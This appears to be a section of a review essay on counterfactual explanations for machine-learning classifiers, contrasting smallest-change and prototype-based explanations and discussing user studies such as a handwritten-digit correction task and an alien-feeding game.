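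Both forms have local versions. On a mild day, the classifier picks the mountain for a friend who likes climbing. Changing either the temperature or the activity to any other value would change the outing, so "mild" and "climbing" are each local necessary reasons. Neither is a global necessary reason, because the classifier also picks the mountain for a skier on a freezing day.

Sufficient reasons have two local versions. The stronger one uses only values that are new to the input and that rule out its class in all circumstances. A hot day is such a reason for the climber. The weaker one only has to work for the given input, as skiing does for the reader on a freezing day. This gives five types in all.

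The main result is that each type of explanation corresponds exactly to a set of formal requirements, so a designer who chooses the requirements also chooses the type. For example, a method never gives an explanation that is compatible with the original class if and only if it produces only global sufficient reasons.

If setting one or more features to fixed values changes the decision for every possible member of a class, then no member can already have those values, since setting them would leave that member unchanged. The values are therefore a global sufficient reason against the class. Conversely, setting the values in any such reason changes the decision for every member. Setting the temperature to mild, for example, changes the decision on every beach day. Setting the activity to skiing changes it for only two of the four combinations that lead to the cinema. On a benchmark, this change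 would have a validity of 50%, but by Amgoud and Cooper's definition skiing isn't a global reason against the cinema.

Adding a fixed amount to a feature is different from setting it to a fixed value. In the first bank example, no fixed increase in income can get everyone approved, because somebody could always have asked for a larger loan. But an income of at least £60,000 and a loan of at most £30,000 guarantee approval for every applicant.

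Global reasons are hard to check. Confirming the weaker kind of local sufficient reason takes only one run of the classifier, on the altered input. Confirming a global reason requires ruling out every possible exception, and 30 yes-or-no features already allow more than a billion inputs. A validity rate from a thousand test cases can therefore reveal an exception, but it can't prove that there are none. Amgoud and Cooper prove that checking a global reason is co-NP-complete for classifiers written as logical formulas, so no known method stays fast in all cases as the number of features grows.

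The strict standard can also exclude useful explanations, such as a rule that fails only for 19-year-olds with 25 years of employment, who don't exist. A lender would want to know that the rule works for all real applicants, and a large sample of them is better evidence of that than a list of every combination of feature values.

### What happens to the differences between inputs

A rigid shift leaves the differences between inputs unchanged. If inputs move different distances along a shared direction, only their differences along that direction change. A prototype path reduces all their differences together. A rule that sets features to fixed values removes the differences in those features and leaves the other differences unchanged. With categorical features, even a rigid shift can remove differences, because all the inputs whose category changes end up in the same category.

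In the two-coordinate example, the prototypes are (2, 1) and (−2, −1), and both classes have the same spread. The step from the first prototype to the second is (−4, −2). Adding it to every member of the first class that the classifier labels correctly changes the decision for about 91% of them, those with a score below 8. Moving each input two-thirds of the way to the opposing prototype changes the decision for the same inputs. But the shift preserves the distances between inputs, while the move toward the prototype reduces them to a third. If we shift the whole first class, it has the same distribution as the second. Moving the inputs toward the prototype leaves them closer together than real members of either class.

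The difference also affects what a reader might wrongly conclude about the classifier. In the earlier example, hair colour has the same average in both classes and no effect on the score, yet the prototype path changes a face's hair, while the shift doesn't. If the class averages did differ in hair colour, the shift would change everybody's hair by the same amount. One could then remove the hair component from the vector and count how many decisions still change. On a prototype path, the change in hair is different for every face, so one would have to remove it separately for each.

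## Two experiments with people: what they draw and what they learn from

Researchers have run few experiments to test whether people misread counterfactual explanations in this way. According to Delaney and colleagues, one survey found that only about 7% of papers on counterfactual explanations tested competing methods on people. Two experiments from 2022 come closest to comparing small changes with typical examples, and their results seem at first to conflict. In one, people who corrected misclassified drawings made large changes, which brought the drawings closer to typical members of the correct class. In the other, people got better at a game when the feedback stayed close to what they had just done.

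### Correcting a misread digit

Delaney and colleagues trained a neural network to read handwritten digits. It labelled 98.93% of the test images correctly, and they picked 50 of the 107 it got wrong. Forty-two computer science students saw each image with the network's label and the correct one, for example a 5 that the network had labelled 3. They were asked to edit the image so that the network would label it correctly. They drew and erased on an enlarged copy, which the software then shrank back to 28 by 28 pixels. Half of the students were told to make the smallest changes possible, and the other half could change as much as they liked.

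Five more students did the same with 30 misread doodles of bicycles, giraffes, helicopters, mushrooms and pizzas. The people who originally drew the doodles had only 20 seconds for each, so some were unfinished.

Delaney and colleagues then gave the same images to four algorithms: Wachter and colleagues' search for the smallest change, Van Looveren and Klaise's prototype method, the latent-space search REVISE, and CEM, which favours small changes but uses an autoencoder to keep the result realistic. Each algorithm produced one altered version of each image, while the students had produced 42 versions of each digit, so the researchers averaged the students' versions and used the average in all comparisons.

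The students' edits changed the digits more than the smallest-change search, CEM and the prototype method did (p < 0.001 for each). REVISE's changes were larger than the students' measured by the sum of the pixel differences, and about the same size by Euclidean distance. Students told to change as little as possible made smaller edits than the others, but Delaney and colleagues report that even these were larger than the algorithms' edits.

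The researchers first chose prototypes, which were real images that together represented each class well. They then compared how the network's weights would change after training on an altered image and after training on a prototype. The more similar the changes, the more alike the two images are for that network. By this measure, the students' edits were closer to the correct class's prototypes than any algorithm's, for both digits and doodles. For example, when the network mistook a helicopter for a mushroom, people added rotor blades, while the algorithms that found an answer changed a few pixels too faintly for anyone to notice.

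The results for realism were less uniform. The table shows them for the digits.

| | Confidence in the new label | IM1 | Local outlier score | Value as training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change | 0.62 | 1.01 | 0.04 | 42.7 |
| CEM | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.04 | 43.2 |
| Prototype method | 0.66 | 1.01 | 0.08 | 49.3 |
| REVISE | 0.33 | 1.04 | 0.32 | 45.8 |
| Students | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.06 | 50.1 |

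Higher scores are better on every measure except IM1, where lower is better. Confidence is averaged over many runs of the network, with different neurons switched off at random in each. The students scored much higher on confidence, but a method that stops soon after the label changes will score low on it by design.

For the last column, Delaney and colleagues used the 50 altered digits as the only training data for a simple classifier, which labels a new digit by its nearest neighbours. A score of 100 would match the 75.57% accuracy that 50 carefully chosen prototypes achieve. The students' and the prototype method's scores correspond to nearly equal accuracies, 37.8% and 37.2%. On the local outlier score, both the prototype method and REVISE did better than the students. So the digits support the claim that people make larger and more recognisable edits more strongly than the claim that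 these edits are more realistic by every standard.

The average of the students' edited images can't be further from the original than the edits are on average, so the students' individual changes were at least as large as the comparison suggests. But averaging also removes individual quirks, so it may have made the human images look more typical than most of the actual drawings.

### Repairing a picture or probing a classifier

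The students knew that a 5 the network had labelled 3 was really a 5, so moving it toward the "other" class meant turning a badly drawn 5 into a better one. Explaining why the network classifies a clear 5 as a 5 and not as a 3 would be a different task, because they would have to spoil a good 5. We can't tell from this experiment whether people would then draw a typical 3 or stop halfway between a 5 and a 3.

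The students also had little chance of finding the network's decision boundary. Delaney and colleagues describe buttons for drawing, erasing and starting again, but none for checking whether the label had changed. Someone correcting a label without knowing where the boundary lies has good reason to go well past it. This could explain why even the students who tried to change as little as possible changed more than the algorithms, which could check the network's output at every step. A person with a drawing tool is also unlikely to draw a pattern of faint specks that happens to change a network's label.

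Delaney and colleagues conclude that people prefer counterfactual explanations that draw on prototypes. The students produced explanations but never compared or rated them, so their edits are only indirect evidence of which explanations they would prefer to receive.

Two earlier studies that Delaney and colleagues review suggest that people find good examples of a class useful, at least for things they already know. In work by Förster and colleagues, people rated explanations for how typical, realistic and suitable they were. Explanations from a method designed for such qualities scored higher than those from Wachter and colleagues' search. Cai and colleagues had 1,150 people draw doodles for a program to identify. When the program got a doodle wrong, seeing similar doodles of the intended object improved people's understanding of the system, but seeing doodles of other objects didn't.

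### Feeding aliens by an unknown rule

In *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer*, Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2022) tested what people learn from explanations when nobody has prior knowledge. Participants played an online game as keepers of a zoo for aliens. In each of 12 rounds, they chose a diet of up to six leaves from each of five plants, and the number of aliens then grew or shrank. The best players earned a bonus.

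The growth rate rose with the amount of plant 2, but only if the diet also contained one or two leaves of plant 4 or at least four leaves of plant 5. The other two plants made no difference. The players didn't know these rules, but after every second round the game showed them their last two diets and, for each, a diet that would have worked better.

For half of the players, this better diet was the one closest to their own that a decision tree predicted would improve growth. For the other half, it was the closest such diet in the tree's training data. Kuhl and colleagues call this second kind of feedback computationally plausible. They expected it to help people more because it would repeatedly show them examples of the real data.

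They recruited 100 people and excluded 26 for reasons such as failing attention checks or giving the same answer throughout. The exclusions removed 10 people from the group given the closest feedback and 16 from the group given feedback from the training data, leaving 40 and 34. If confusing feedback made some players give up and click at random, excluding them would have made the training-data group look better than it was.

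Contrary to what Kuhl and colleagues had expected, the players with the closest feedback ended up with more aliens. The difference between the groups depended on the round (p = .017 for the interaction) and was 0.69 standard deviations in round 11 and 1.10 in round 12. The test statistics for these two rounds seem to be mixed up in the preprint, because the larger t value appears beside the smaller difference and the larger p value. The interaction and the sizes of the differences are therefore a better guide than those statistics.

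A widening gap doesn't by itself show that one group kept learning faster, because growth compounds. If ten aliens increase by 10% each round, there are 12 after two rounds and 31 after twelve. If they increase by 20% each round, there are 14 after two rounds and 89 after twelve. A constant difference in the quality of the diets can therefore be hard to see at first and large by the end.

After the game, the players had to say which plants mattered. Guessing would classify 2.5 of the five plants correctly on average. The players with feedback from the training data got 3.2 right, which is better than chance (p = .005), while those with the closest feedback got 2.9, which isn't reliably better (p = .33). The difference between the two groups could easily be due to chance (p = .26), so it doesn't show that the training-data group understood the rule better. Both groups did better than chance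 at identifying the irrelevant plants. They also took about as long as each other to decide and found the feedback about equally helpful.

The closest feedback therefore improved people's choices without measurably improving their ability to describe the rule, possibly because players could do well by copying the suggested diet, or moving toward it, without working out why it was better. Kuhl and colleagues suggest that closer feedback may have helped because a diet similar to one's own seems more plausible, because narrowly missing a better result motivates people, or because larger differences are harder to keep in mind. The experiment can't separate these possibilities.

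### Why the results don't contradict each other

People may not learn most from the kind of explanation they would draw. When a program misreads someone's handwritten 5, that person may well draw a textbook 5 as the correction, but learn more about their own handwriting from seeing the one stroke that caused the error. Delaney and colleagues measured only what people drew, and Kuhl and colleagues measured only how well people used the explanations they were given.

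The participants also differed in what they already knew. The students knew what a typical 5 looks like, so they could aim for one, while the zookeepers had no idea what a good diet for aliens was. Kuhl and colleagues point out that any diet is equally believable to a beginner, so restricting the feedback to diets from the training data can't make it more believable.

When the program could choose only from diets in the training data, it still looked for the one closest to the player's own, so these diets were not prototypes either. Different players therefore received different diets, whereas a prototype would have led them all toward one typical successful diet. The game also had no opposing class whose average could serve as a prototype, because the aliens' growth rate was a number rather than a class.

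The diets in the training data were no more common or sensible than the others, because Kuhl and colleagues sampled them from a list that contained every possible diet equally often. They kept the sample small enough to leave out at least two-thirds of the possible diets, so that the two kinds of feedback would differ. In a bank's data, by contrast, some combinations of values are impossible, and an explanation that avoids them has an advantage. In the game, feedback based on the training data called for larger changes that were no more realistic. The result is good evidence that beginners do better with smaller changes when all changes are equally realistic.

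### Ratings and choices in later studies

In later experiments, researchers asked people to judge counterfactual explanations or choose between them. None of the experiments described here compares the smallest change with a step toward a prototype, but several test assumptions behind one or the other.

In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026), Liedeker, Ell and colleagues used Van Looveren and Klaise's prototype method to explain decisions about whether a mushroom is poisonous, how obese a person is, and whether a patient has heart disease. The method found a valid counterfactual for only 47% of the test cases. From these counterfactuals, they selected 85 that varied widely on seven standard measures. Each of 167 people rated 12 of the 85 for accuracy, clarity, plausibility, detail and how satisfying they were.

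Across the three datasets, a counterfactual's average rating had almost no relation to its distance from the original or from the training data. Only the trust score was related to the ratings, with a correlation of 0.31 (p = .004). This score compares an altered record's distance to its new class with its distance to the nearest other class, so a record well inside its new class has a high score. The result gives some support to typical counterfactuals, but the trust score accounts for only about 9% of the variation in the ratings.

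The pattern also changed with the topic. Liedeker and colleagues conclude that people preferred fewer and smaller changes to the mushrooms, with correlations between −0.38 and −0.64, and that for obesity they preferred explanations that covered more of the features important to the model. For heart disease, no measure was reliably related to the ratings. The directions of these preferences are uncertain because the rating scale ran from 1 for "definitely yes" to 4 for "definitely no", and it is unclear from the paper whether the researchers reversed it before calculating the correlations. If they didn't, people liked larger changes to the mushrooms and disliked high trust scores. Either way, no measure predicted the ratings consistently, and combining several measures hardly helped.

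Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues (2025), in *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, asked people to imagine that a bank had refused them a loan and to choose between two ways of getting it approved. In a pilot with 20 people, one option was closer to the application by the standard distance, which treats a change across a feature's whole range as equally large for every feature. The other was closer by a distance that weighted each feature by how hard the researchers thought it was to change. People chose the option that was closer by the standard distance 64% of the time.

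This doesn't mean they cared about the standard distance. In their comments, they disagreed with the researchers, and with one another, about what was hard to change. One participant would rather have moved from a private employer to a government job than borrow less. Participants also rejected options that they thought changed any single feature too much.

In a two-day study with about 40 people, Choudhury and colleagues estimated each person's own weights and limits. A model based on these predicted people's choices with 84% accuracy. The nearest counterfactual therefore depends on how each applicant measures distance, and a program that uses the same formula for everybody will often recommend the wrong one. The study didn't test whether applicants would rather see a typical approved case, because neither option was chosen for being typical.

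An earlier experiment suggests that giving several explanations the same end point can help people see a pattern. Warren, Keane and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Groups of Instances Counterfactually for XAI*, used a classifier that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000. Suppose Tom works 43 hours a week, Mary 40 and Joe 22. Separate explanations might be that the prediction would have changed if Tom had worked 50 hours, Mary 62 and Joe 45. A group explanation uses 50 hours for all three. The idea came from dairy farmers, who wanted to know what several sick cows had in common rather than get a separate explanation for each.

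The 207 participants first predicted the incomes of 40 people and saw an explanation after each prediction. They then made predictions for another 40 people without help. Warren and colleagues report "modest but definite improvements" in understanding from the group explanations. Group explanations resemble a prototype path in that everyone moves to the same values, which come from real members of the higher-income class, but they change only a few of each person's features.

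However, the separate explanations in this comparison weren't the smallest changes. In the example, Mary's explanation gives 62 hours, even though the group explanation shows that 50 would have been enough. So the benefit may come partly from removing needless variation, and a set of true smallest changes might have revealed the pattern as well.

Other recent studies have looked at how much control people have over the explanations. *The role of user feedback in enhancing understanding and trust* (Suffian, Kuhl and colleagues, 2025) used a new version of the alien game to compare two methods that take the player's input into account. The analysis included 70 of the 101 participants, and 24 of those 70 received no explanations. The method built around user feedback led to better performance, understanding and trust than the one designed to offer varied options.

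*Counterfactual explanations with varying parameter control* (Kölmel, Becker and colleagues, 2026) kept the amount of information equal and changed only who controlled the settings. When the 64 participants had control, they explored the explanations differently but understood the classifier no better. They felt most confident in their understanding when nobody could change the settings, which is one more reason not to measure learning by people's own ratings.

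### A direct test of the two paths

To test directly whether people understand a classifier, researchers need to know what it relies on. For *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) built such a classifier. They generated pictures of two kinds of abstract animal made of blocks, called Peeky and Stretchy, which differ in the position of their legs. The animals' colour and the shape of their blocks also depended partly on the class, but the background colour did not. The researchers changed one attribute at a time to measure how much the trained network relied on each. Changing the legs flipped 41.7% of its decisions, the animal's colour 7.1%, the shape of the blocks 3.9% and the background 2.6%. The background had no consistent effect in either direction.

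The counterfactuals were made with an invertible network and followed its weight vector w in latent space, which is the direction of the shortest Euclidean path to the decision boundary. In the main study, 240 people tried to find out which attributes the network used. Some saw these counterfactuals, some saw highlighted image regions that stood for concepts the network might use, and some saw 50 ordinary pictures sorted by the network's score. The counterfactuals worked about as well as the sorted pictures overall and better for some attributes. Both worked better than the concepts.

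To compare the two paths, one could add a group that sees the same animals move toward the prototype of the opposing class. Backgrounds range from red to blue in both classes, so both prototypes should have a background in between. On the prototype path, an animal on a red background would turn into the other kind while its background faded toward purple, whereas on the nearest-boundary path the background should hardly change. If people who saw the prototype path said more often than the other group that the network used the background, they would be making the mistake expected from the geometry.

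The number of examples would matter. Someone who sees one red background fade may think the decision depends on the background. After fifty animals, a viewer may notice that red and blue backgrounds both fade toward purple, whichever way the class changes, and rule the background out.

The prototype path also makes larger changes, so a difference between the groups could come from the size of the changes rather than their direction. To separate the two, another group should see the nearest-boundary path extended past the boundary until its changes are as large as the prototype path's. Familiarity may explain much of the difference between the digits and the aliens, so half of each group should study labelled animals before seeing any explanations.

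Participants should answer separate questions about the network and about the animals. They could say which attributes affect the network's decisions, predict its labels for new pictures, and describe how a typical Peeky differs from a typical Stretchy. The nearest-boundary path should help most with the question about the network's decisions, and the prototype path with the description of the animals. Each group would need about 64 people for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between two groups, compared with the 40 and 34 who fed the aliens.
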